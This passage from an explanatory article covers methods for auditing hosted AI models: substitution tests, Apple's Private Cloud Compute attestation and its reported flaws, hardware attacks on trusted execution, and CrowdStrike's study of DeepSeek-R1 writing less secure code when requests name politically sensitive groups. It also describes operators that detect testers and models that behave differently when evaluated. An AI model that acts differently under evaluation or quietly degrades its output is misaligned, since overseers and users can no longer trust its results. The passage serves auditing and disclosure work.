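The MMD is a squared distance, so rerouting only a tenth of requests to the substitute gives a hundredth of the MMD that rerouting all of them would. In the yes-or-no example, rerouting 10% of requests would raise the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 54% and give an MMD of 0.0032 instead of 0.32. In practice, Cai and colleagues found that when a quantised model supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service.

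Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. They need its weights but no internal data from the operator. The method has four steps:

1. Run the advertised model over each answer and calculate how surprising each token is, as −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 50% scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9.
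2. Subtract the total surprise the model would expect from its own writing and divide by the standard deviation. A typical answer then scores around 0.
3. Adjust for the operator's temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random. A higher temperature makes the whole batch more surprising, so the tester finds the temperature at which the scores average out closest to zero.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3, and flag the service if there are too many.

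The limit in the last step has to allow for legitimate differences in how operators run the same model. Operators choose their own temperature, may exclude unlikely tokens or discourage repetition, and often add a system prompt. Mei and colleagues generated answers under 16 to 19 such configurations and set the limit high enough to keep false alarms to about 5% under each. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they flagged a service if more than 7 of 200 answers scored above 3.

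They tested the method on hosts of this model and of Google's Gemma-4-31B. These are some of their detection rates when a substitute supplied 10% of the answers:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers | 200 calls | 400 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous Qwen release, run by an outside host | Short | 33% | 62% |
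| Qwen3.8-27B | The same | Long | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous Qwen release, run by its developer | Long | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | A related model that is cheaper to run | Short | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | The same | Long | 100% | 100% |

With 200 calls, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and answer type. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. Mei and colleagues also adapted the MMD test and a newer test based on ranks to tolerate the same honest differences, but the adapted tests caught none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on. The method itself failed on the previous Qwen release (fourth row), catching it at most 7% of the time even when it supplied a quarter of the long answers. This failure is serious because a recent model from the same family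 is an obvious choice for a dishonest operator.

The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that Mei and colleagues classed as honest and ordinary. They excluded from this group services that added their own system prompt, ignored the temperature setting or used 4-bit weights. One excluded service, which openly added a system prompt, set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A flagged operator might therefore have changed only the system prompt.

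The researchers classified the services using the operators' descriptions and a short test of the temperature setting. They had no independent proof that the 26 services always ran the advertised model. If one of these services secretly rerouted a few requests and the method missed it, the researchers would have counted that as a correct result. They also created the substitutions themselves by mixing answers from two models, and no operator was trying to defeat the test.

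### When nobody outside has a copy

A customer of a closed model such as GPT-5 has no trusted copy to run, but someone who buys access through a reseller can at least compare the reseller's service with the developer's official one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three of 17 unofficial resellers, whose services it calls shadow APIs. Researchers had used these 17 services in 187 academic papers. The resellers charge low prices and provide access from countries where the developers don't sell.

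Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of the three resellers with LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that identifies models from their answers to a few chosen questions. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), LLMmap distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers matched a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

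The researchers also tested LLMmap on six services of their own, where they knew which model was running. On the services that ran the advertised model, 3% of its results were false alarms. At that rate, 24 such services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is a poor explanation for the 11 mismatches. Two services sold as smaller OpenAI models matched larger, more expensive ones, so saving money doesn't explain every mismatch. Zhang and colleagues rightly treat a fingerprint as evidence of a model's identity, not proof.

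The developer's own service can only be compared with earlier versions of itself. A customer can save its answers in March, repeat the prompts in June and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much the two sets of answers differ. A cheaper method is to track token probabilities, which are very sensitive to changes in the model's weights, but many operators don't reveal them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, revealed these probabilities.

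*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can greatly change how often the model chooses each one. If one token's score is 0.01 higher than the other's and the temperature is 0.01, the model chooses the higher-scoring token about 73% of the time. If a change in the weights then puts the other token ahead by 0.01, that share falls to 27%. At a temperature of 1, the same change would only lower it from 50.25% to 49.75%. The method needs only the text of the answers and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of this kind.

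A comparison over time can't detect a provider that served the wrong model from the first day, and it doesn't show whether a change made the model worse. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which the share of answers containing directly executable code fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 because the model added extra formatting around the code. This broke customers' programs, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

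### The right model can still be unsafe

A substitution test measures only how closely a service matches a trusted copy of the model. If someone planted a backdoor in the model before the developer released it, the service and the trusted copy both contain it, and the test finds no difference.

The right weights can also give bad answers because of the settings, instructions and software around them. Panin, who argues that companies should run open models on their own hardware, describes Anthropic's April 2026 explanation for complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and added an instruction to be brief, which made the code worse. A bug had also discarded earlier reasoning when a user returned after a pause. None of these faults involved changing the model. Customers have since sued Anthropic, alleging that it wrongfully degraded their paid subscriptions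 between March and May.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap at the resellers. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a medical exam, while all three resellers' versions scored about 37%. Yet the fingerprinting tool LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers may have run the right model with bad settings, or the fingerprint may have been wrong. Either way, a hospital that relied on the fingerprint would have accepted a service that answered most of the exam questions incorrectly.

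The resellers' Gemini also gave less harmful answers than the official one when the researchers tried to bypass its safety restrictions. Someone who tested Gemini through these resellers would have overestimated the official model's safety.

### Operators who recognise the tester

A dishonest operator can give testers the real model at little expense, because they send only a tiny share of its requests. Cai and colleagues describe an operator that compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends any matches to the advertised model, and uses a cheaper one for everyone else. It could also send fewer requests to the cheaper model when it sees signs of an audit, such as repeated prompts. Gao and colleagues' test is especially vulnerable to this because it sends each prompt about ten times. The operator can withhold token probabilities too, or supply genuine ones only to suspected testers.

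Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car's driving wheels on rollers and the driver following a published pattern of speeds. The engine software used the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect these tests. It ran the full emission controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

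Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by fitting portable equipment to three diesel cars in 2013 and measuring their emissions in ordinary traffic. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

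The road measurements didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did little to help. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. In its 2017 guilty plea, the company admitted that employees had also used an update to make cars already on the road better at detecting tests.

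Outsiders can test a hosted model by checking answers that the service gave in ordinary use. A hospital could save the summaries it receives during a normal week and score them afterwards with a method like API-TAIL, which needs only one answer per prompt. Neither the operator nor a model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation would have special test questions to recognise. But the hospital would need the advertised model's weights, so this works only for open models.

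Volkswagen's software couldn't distinguish a researcher on the road from any other driver, but the operator of a hosted model can see which account sent each request. It could give the advertised model to customers with the expertise to check and a cheaper one to the rest, much as Crypto AG sold sound and rigged versions of the same machine. The hospital's result would then be valid for the hospital but not for a small clinic using the same service. Cai and colleagues conclude that no method based on software alone can reliably catch a determined operator. They consider attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is running, the most robust alternative if operators agree to provide it.

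## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: proof of what software is running

Apple provides attestation for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service it announced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Before a device sends a request, the server has to prove which software it is running.

A messaging company can carry encrypted messages that it cannot read, but a language model needs readable text. The operator of an ordinary AI service can promise not to keep that text, but Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that outsiders generally can't check whether the promise is kept. An update might accidentally start recording requests, or an engineer might copy them while repairing a fault. Apple says it aims to prevent anyone but the user, including its own staff, from ever reading a request, and to have the server delete the request after answering.

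### From startup to answer

A request involves five steps:

1. The server starts, and its chip measures the software and allows only programs that Apple has signed.
2. The chip signs a statement containing this measurement and the server's public key.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a public log of Apple's releases.
4. If the log contains the measurement, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.
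5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The measurement is a hash, a fixed-length number calculated from the software. With the common hash function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single bit of the software would change its measurement, and the device would not send anything.

The signed statement has to include the server's public key. Otherwise a dishonest server could pass on an honest server's statement with its own public key, and the device would encrypt the request with that key. The matching private key stays in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, and Apple says no one can copy the key from there.

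Signatures alone would not protect users from Apple, which could sign a version that copies requests. The transparency log makes this harder to hide, because devices reject any version that isn't in it. Its operator can add entries but can't remove or alter them unnoticed. A simple way to build such a log is to hash each entry together with the previous hash, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. Practical logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets a device check one entry among a million with about 20 hashes. People still have to compare their copies of the log, since a dishonest operator could show one log to a phone and another to researchers.

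Someone still has to examine each release recorded in the log. Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant update comes out. A phone may therefore send data to a server running software that no outsider has read. If that software were malicious, the log would help prove it, but only after users had sent their requests.

Apple could also change what the service does. The security firm Trail of Bits asked in *PCC* (2024) whether Apple would eventually use the service to train models. Attestation would not prevent this. Apple could log a new version that kept requests for training, and devices would accept it unless Apple had also programmed them not to. Outsiders would have to find the change in the code.

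### Hiding who sent the request

Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might get physical access to a server and defeat some of its protections. It therefore tries to stop anyone from steering a chosen person's requests to a particular machine. An outside company relays each request and hides the device's internet address from Apple. The servers that distribute requests don't receive the sender's identity.

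Suppose an attacker has compromised 5 of 10,000 servers, and each device encrypts its request for 10 servers chosen at random. The chance that at least one compromised server can read a given request is about 10 × 5/10,000, or 0.5%. The attacker could collect a small random sample of requests but could not single out those of a particular politician. Trail of Bits notes that this also limits the harm from hardware that leaks data.

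Apple still has to check that a request comes from an eligible device. It does this with blind signatures, which let it sign a token without seeing it. In an example with small numbers, Apple signs a number by raising it to the secret power 7 and keeping only the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the public power 3 and again keeping only the remainder after division by 33.

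The device needs a signature on 5. It picks the random number 2 and multiplies 5 by 2^3 to get 40, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. Apple signs 7 by computing 7^7, which leaves 28 when divided by 33, and returns 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14^3 = 2,744 leaves 5 when divided by 33. Apple saw 7 and 28 when it signed, but later sees 5 and 14. With real tokens, any token could have come from any signing session, given some choice of random number, so Apple can't tell which device received which token.

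This design also makes it harder to give testers special treatment, a problem with ordinary hosted models. Apple can't easily route a known tester to a better model if it doesn't know who sent the request. The software could still look for test questions in the text, but that code would be in the published release, where researchers might find it.

### What researchers could inspect

In October 2024 Apple publicly released a security guide, the source code for some important components, and a Virtual Research Environment. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, this environment runs the server software on a Mac with only minor changes. Researchers can download each release, compare it with the transparency log, run it and modify it. They can also send requests to the software, but it answers with demonstration models.

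Apple offered these maximum rewards:

| What a researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| Running any code on a server, with any permissions, through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Getting a user's request data, or sensitive information about the requests, through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Getting such information from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
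| Accidental disclosure of data through a configuration mistake | $50,000 |

The log and attestation give outsiders one advantage over Huawei's inspectors by tying the published software to the running servers. But outsiders don't have all the source code, and they can't compile what they have into an identical program, so they must examine much of the software as machine instructions.

The amount they need to examine is also growing. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, has a copy of the guide's table of contents that lists image generation, analysis of home security videos, and an agent that keeps some information between requests.

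Apple also pays for outside audits of how it sets up and protects the servers. Apple (2026) published Ernst & Young's report for the year ending 30 April 2026. These audits cover a part of the system that researchers can't inspect from a Mac, but Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services.

### What they found

All these protections depend on the user's device making the checks. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. They also found that the device decides when to use PCC without telling the user, and that there is no setting to keep all requests on the device.

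The researchers then altered the tokens on their own devices and sent requests to Apple's real servers. Each device has a long-lived token and uses it to obtain single-use ones. Apple's documentation says the server checks that the two belong together, but requests still worked when the researchers swapped in tokens from another Mac. They could also use a single-use token two to five times. The servers accepted long-lived tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros, although Apple's published source code contains a check for this.

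These faults mainly weaken Apple's defences against abuse of the service and don't expose users' requests. But someone who relied on the source code would have been wrong about the signature check. Querying the live service showed that it behaved differently from the code. Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists but Apple has not switched it on.

They identified a possible privacy problem in which a value stored with each single-use token can link it to the device's long-lived token, and so reveal which requests came from the same device. Only the server that processes a request receives everything needed to make this link, so users depend on that server's software not to record the link.

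The researchers also found that answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is expected if the server deletes its data, but the test can't prove deletion, because a server could keep a copy without using it in later answers.

In 2026 Drinor Selmanaj, a researcher at the security company Sentry, showed how an attacker could change a server's behaviour during startup. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that a setup program unpacked downloaded archives without checking that the files stayed in the intended folder, so an attacker who supplied a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the server with full administrator rights. In the published source code, a function meant to validate the configuration was empty.

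Selmanaj used the flaw in the Virtual Research Environment to send the server's activity records to his own machine. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) reports that the records contained request identifiers, timing and token counts, but that he did not demonstrate any theft of prompts. The altered server looked the same as a clean one in every part of the attestation that he could inspect.

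Selmanaj had added a settings file that Apple's approved software followed, so he had not needed to add a program. If attestation does not also cover the settings that programs read, it can correctly identify every program on a server and still miss a change in what those programs do. Even when every file is measured, attestation identifies the software but does not show that it obeys a security policy, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out.

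Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000. According to Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, the attacker would need a privileged network position, and a later release fixed the problem. Selmanaj says the flaw compromised PCC's privacy and security guarantees. He demonstrated it on a research copy, so no one has proved that the same attack would have worked in Apple's data centres. Still, he could find the flaw because Apple had let outsiders run the server software, which customers of most hosted models can't do.

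### Google's data centres and rival services

PCC originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud for its most demanding requests, using Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple devices will still accept only software that Apple has approved.

The Intel and Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the cloud company's own software. Apple says it does not rely on this alone. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on chips from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google Cloud machine in the service. These precautions are sensible, but *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that users now have to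 trust more companies, hardware and supply chains. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the first users did not have all of them.

Google and Meta both announced services similar to Apple's in 2025. Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models on its own chips, and Meta's Private Processing supports AI features in WhatsApp. Google Cloud also gives developers code for building their own service, in which an app encrypts prompts so that only a protected server can read them. Customers of any of these services, like Apple's, need to know which software the measurement covers, who can inspect that software, and whether their device refuses to send data when the check fails.

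### Attacks on trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues point out that protected hardware slows a model down less than cryptographic proofs do, but requires customers to trust the infrastructure. Three attacks in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed how much the hardware's protection depends on physical security.

Intel and AMD server processors encrypt data before storing it in separate memory modules. The researchers placed a small device between the processor and the memory that could observe or redirect the encrypted data. The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for the other two attacks cost about $1,000 or less. Writing the same data to the same place in memory always produced the same encrypted result, so an observer could tell when a value repeated. The researchers could sometimes use these patterns to work out secret keys.

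The most damaging keys to lose are those that sign attestations. Someone who has such a key can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. The signature would be valid, so the customer's device would send its data. TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI models, because that protection relies partly on the processor's attestation. The paper showed that an attacker could run a model without the protection while appearing to have it.

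Intel and AMD replied that their protections were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical controls reduced the risk to its chips. These answers are reasonable for customers who worry about hackers on the internet but trust their cloud provider's building and staff, and poor for customers who suspect the provider, because it has physical access to the machines.

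Apple's precautions should make such an attack harder on Google Cloud. A key stolen from a machine outside the service should be useless if devices accept only recorded machines, and a stolen Intel key should not be enough where attestation also requires another vendor's chip. But someone who can open a server can tamper with both chips, so the two protections might not be independent. Apple photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution, seals the machines with tamper switches and has an outside observer monitor later checks. The three teams attacked Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't show whether Apple's own chips would resist a similar attack.

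### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that binds the operator to them without revealing them. With each answer, the operator sends a proof that the answer came from those weights. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

Such a check can be much quicker than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the operator claims that two matrices A and B multiply to give C:

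A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

A semicolon separates the rows. The customer picks a random list of numbers r, such as (2, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Here Br = (28, 38), and both A(Br) and Cr equal (104, 236). If the operator had changed the 50 in C to 51, Cr would be (104, 239), and the customer would notice. A wrong answer can pass by luck, but choosing the numbers in r at random from a large range makes this very unlikely.

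Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each takes 10^12 individual multiplications by the usual method, while the check takes about 3 × 10^8. In this simple version the customer needs to see A and B, which would reveal the weights. Full proof systems use related random checks but let the customer work from the commitment instead. They also have to cover steps that aren't matrix multiplications, and producing the proof takes the operator far longer than running the model.

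"zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" reported in 2024 that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Without a proof, a graphics processor can do such a run in about a second or less, so the proof took hundreds of times longer. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, proved a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model about a hundredth of that size, in under 25 seconds. Proofs are therefore too slow for everyday use of the largest models, though an operator could prove a few answers that customers choose at random after receiving them.

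### From the right weights to sound ones

Both methods can identify a model more precisely than comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. If the attestation covers the weights, a customer using an open model can hash the published file and compare the result with the service's measurement. Even a slightly compressed version would have a different hash. A cryptographic proof can show that the operator used the weights it committed to.

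But neither method shows whether those weights are sound. If someone backdoored the model before it was measured, it would still have a valid hash and pass a substitution test.

Outside researchers have detailed access to the software around Apple's model but little access to the model itself. Dittmar and colleagues had to build their own tools to send it ordinary test questions. When they used Apple's 2024 method of asking questions, the model scored below Apple's published figures on a general-knowledge exam. They suspected that different settings explained most of the gap but could not rule out that Apple had tested a different version of the model.

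Attestation could make a deeper examination of the weights more useful. An assessor with full access could publish the hash of the weights it examined, and customers' devices could refuse to use a model with any other weights. The operator could no longer show assessors one model and serve customers another, but customers would still be exposed to any backdoor the assessor missed.

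## DeepSeek-R1: testing without the developer's help, and how flaws are reported

Apple invited outsiders to examine its software and paid them for the faults they found. The American security company CrowdStrike was able to test the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 without an invitation because DeepSeek had published the model's weights in January 2025. In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Tibet or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

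CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. Other researchers later tried to repeat the experiment and found no effect.

### 30,250 requests per model

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. In every request, the researchers told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added phrases unrelated to the task, such as "for a financial institution" and "based in Tibet". They tried 121 combinations of phrases and sent each request five times because a model's answers vary, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

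Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. To check this judge, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 randomly chosen answers by hand. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

Without any added phrase, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, measured relative to the baseline (27.2/19 ≈ 1.43). In absolute terms, the increase is about eight vulnerable answers per hundred.

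For comparison, CrowdStrike describes two Western open models, which it doesn't name, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. Cyber Daily, an Australian news site, gives a baseline of 16% for one Western competitor. But CrowdStrike published no figures for how the political phrases affected the Western models' code, so readers can't tell how unusual R1's response was. The difference in refusals is clearer, since R1 refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong and the Western models almost always wrote the code.

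### How much of the difference is due to "Tibet"?

CrowdStrike used a controlled comparison, changing one feature of the input, keeping everything else the same and measuring whether the output changed. The output should not depend on a feature that is irrelevant to the task. The method needs only black-box access, but the tester has to guess which feature to change. CrowdStrike concedes that political biases in a Chinese model were fairly easy to anticipate.

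The Tibet example changes two features at once, because it adds an industrial control system as well as a place. CrowdStrike had given earlier results to the Washington Post in September 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats some of them. They include a figure for an industrial control system with no political phrase:

| Request | Share of vulnerable answers | Published |
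| --- | --- | --- |
| No added phrase | 19% | November |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | September |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | November |
| Industrial control system for the Islamic State | 42.1% | September |

If all four figures come from the same experiment, "Tibet" accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 percentage points. Each combination of phrases received 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers and 22.8% is 57. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 4.4 points about a quarter of the time.

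The gap between 19% and 27.2% would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tried 120 combinations besides the baseline, so three or four should show such a gap by chance.

Averages across many settings would be stronger evidence. CrowdStrike's list of phrases adds up to 121 combinations if each political phrase appeared in 12 settings, which would give 3,000 answers per phrase, easily enough to detect a four-point difference. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. It may have calculated this from such averages, but it has not published them.

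The judge could also have created a difference that wasn't there, if it scored code more harshly because a comment mentioned Tibet. Errors that were equally common whatever the request said would only make a real difference harder to detect. The 85 answers scored by hand are too few to check for this bias, since fewer than one per combination came from R1.

Refusals complicate the results for some groups. R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State, and the tasks it answered may have been harder to program securely than those it refused.

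In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether six models, including R1, wrote less secure code for industries such as banking and nuclear power. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of programs written for neutral requests and 11.4% of those written for industry requests. This gap could easily be chance, and it came entirely from two of the nine kinds of task. The industry requests also left out an example and an exact format that the neutral requests included, so the change of wording had changed the task too. When the researchers kept these details and changed only the terminology, the rate was 13.2%.

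The study also included a placebo test with online shopping and online education, where security should matter less than at a nuclear plant. The rate was 10.5%, so the small difference had nothing to do with critical industries. Because the study did not test political phrases, it doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's findings.

### A failed replication

A more direct challenge came from researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes an experiment that tested two of CrowdStrike's political phrases and a neutral control on 20 tasks, with five answers to each. The researchers saw no noticeable difference, even after they replaced the five-point score with a yes-or-no question about each task's likely flaw. They also tried 282 tasks from a public security test that uses a scanner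 instead of a language model as judge, and again saw no noticeable difference.

These experiments were small. With 100 answers per phrase, a true rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time, and with 282 answers, about 64% of the time. In the MATS experiment, 85% of R1's answers were already vulnerable without any political phrase, which left little room for an increase. One reader suspected that the scoring was wrong, but after reading the answers concluded that the code really was that insecure.

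The MATS researchers said that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike's post left out many details of the experiment. Their failure therefore doesn't refute CrowdStrike's result, but nobody has independently confirmed it either.

Anyone who tries again should check which copy of R1 they are using. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from the other models' answers, but those from the copy hosted by Amazon did not. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used Amazon's service for all their tests.

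In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reported that four newer Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when testers posed as US government users, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). This doesn't fit well with CrowdStrike's results, in which R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients. Both findings could be right, since the models and the wording were different, but together they don't support the simple explanation that Chinese models sabotage China's opponents.

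### Why the numbers cannot show intent

A perfect replication would show that the phrases made R1's code worse, but not why. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain the cause, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the effect may be an accidental result of training R1 to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and the model might then behave badly in general when a request mentions them. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated tasks.

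The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions another possibility, that R1 saw fewer good programming examples connected with places like Tibet. A deliberate instruction, a side effect of political training and a shortage of examples could all produce the same 27.2%. An investigator would need R1's training data and internal instructions to tell these causes apart, and DeepSeek has not published them.

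Because R1's weights are open, CrowdStrike could run the model itself, without the filters that DeepSeek might add to its app or API, so the refusals must have come from the weights. The researchers could also read R1's reasoning. In some cases it described Falun Gong as sensitive, turned to the technical work and included a detailed plan for the code, but the model then refused to write it.

Running the model locally also meant that DeepSeek couldn't recognise the testers, give them a different model or close their account.

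### Terms of service and the 2024 safe harbour proposal

Researchers who test a hosted model don't have that protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in March 2024. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as bypassing a model's restrictions. Companies could take legal action or close a researcher's account without explanation.

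Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how common or justified the suspensions were. In one public case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and the company repeatedly suspended his account. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

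Companies restrict testing mainly to deter misuse. A researcher who asks for weapon instructions to test a filter may send the same request as someone who wants a weapon, and telling them apart takes time and money. At a 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there was no clear way to know which outside evaluators to trust. These are good reasons to investigate dangerous requests, but a ban deters honest researchers more than it deters criminals, because researchers need their accounts for other work.

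Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

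Under the proposal, the company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. The company's promise could not protect anyone from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

Under the technical safe harbour, universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers and give them special API keys. This would reduce favouritism, but a dishonest operator could easily recognise testers by their keys. The proposal's other option, in which researchers use ordinary accounts and appeal if the company suspends them, is safer for testing what ordinary customers receive.

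### One flaw, many developers

A researcher who finds a flaw then has to decide whom to tell. With TETRA, coordinated disclosure involved one standards body and a known group of manufacturers. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said he had no equivalent procedure for AI models and mostly just wrote a paper and put it online. It also wasn't clear whether he should warn other companies that had built the flawed model into their products.

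Flaws can spread between models because developers use similar designs and training data, some of which may be poisoned, and because they train new models on the answers of older ones. The smaller model in CrowdStrike's test was a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's answers, and it often showed the same biases more strongly. A warning sent only to DeepSeek would not have reached everyone who used that model.

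In 2025 Longpre and researchers from more than a dozen institutions proposed a standard report for AI flaws and legal protection for the people who file one. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains that a new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass information to affected companies and keep a public record of flaws and repairs. At the time, people who found a flaw either emailed the developer, often without getting a reply, or posted about it on social media.

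A working demonstration, FLARE-AI, followed in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as a website where anyone can prepare a flaw report by filling in six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. The site identifies which developers, security agencies and incident databases the flaw concerns. They estimate that notifying a dozen organisations without it could take a day or more. So far, the site delivers reports only to the few organisations that have agreed to receive them, and researchers still have to download the report and send it to the rest.

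Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they differed in what information they collected and what they allowed researchers to publish. Some companies also pay for reports through bounty programmes. HackerOne, which runs these programmes for other companies, supported one for Anthropic that covered flaws in AI models. In 2024, however, the legal protection in most AI companies' bounty programmes covered only conventional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account.

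According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, many reporting channels require researchers to sign broad confidentiality agreements, and developers grade the reports by criteria they don't explain. A developer can therefore learn of a flaw, decide it is minor and prevent the finder from telling anyone else. Few companies are legally required to let outsiders check such decisions.

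### Reproducing and repairing a model's fault

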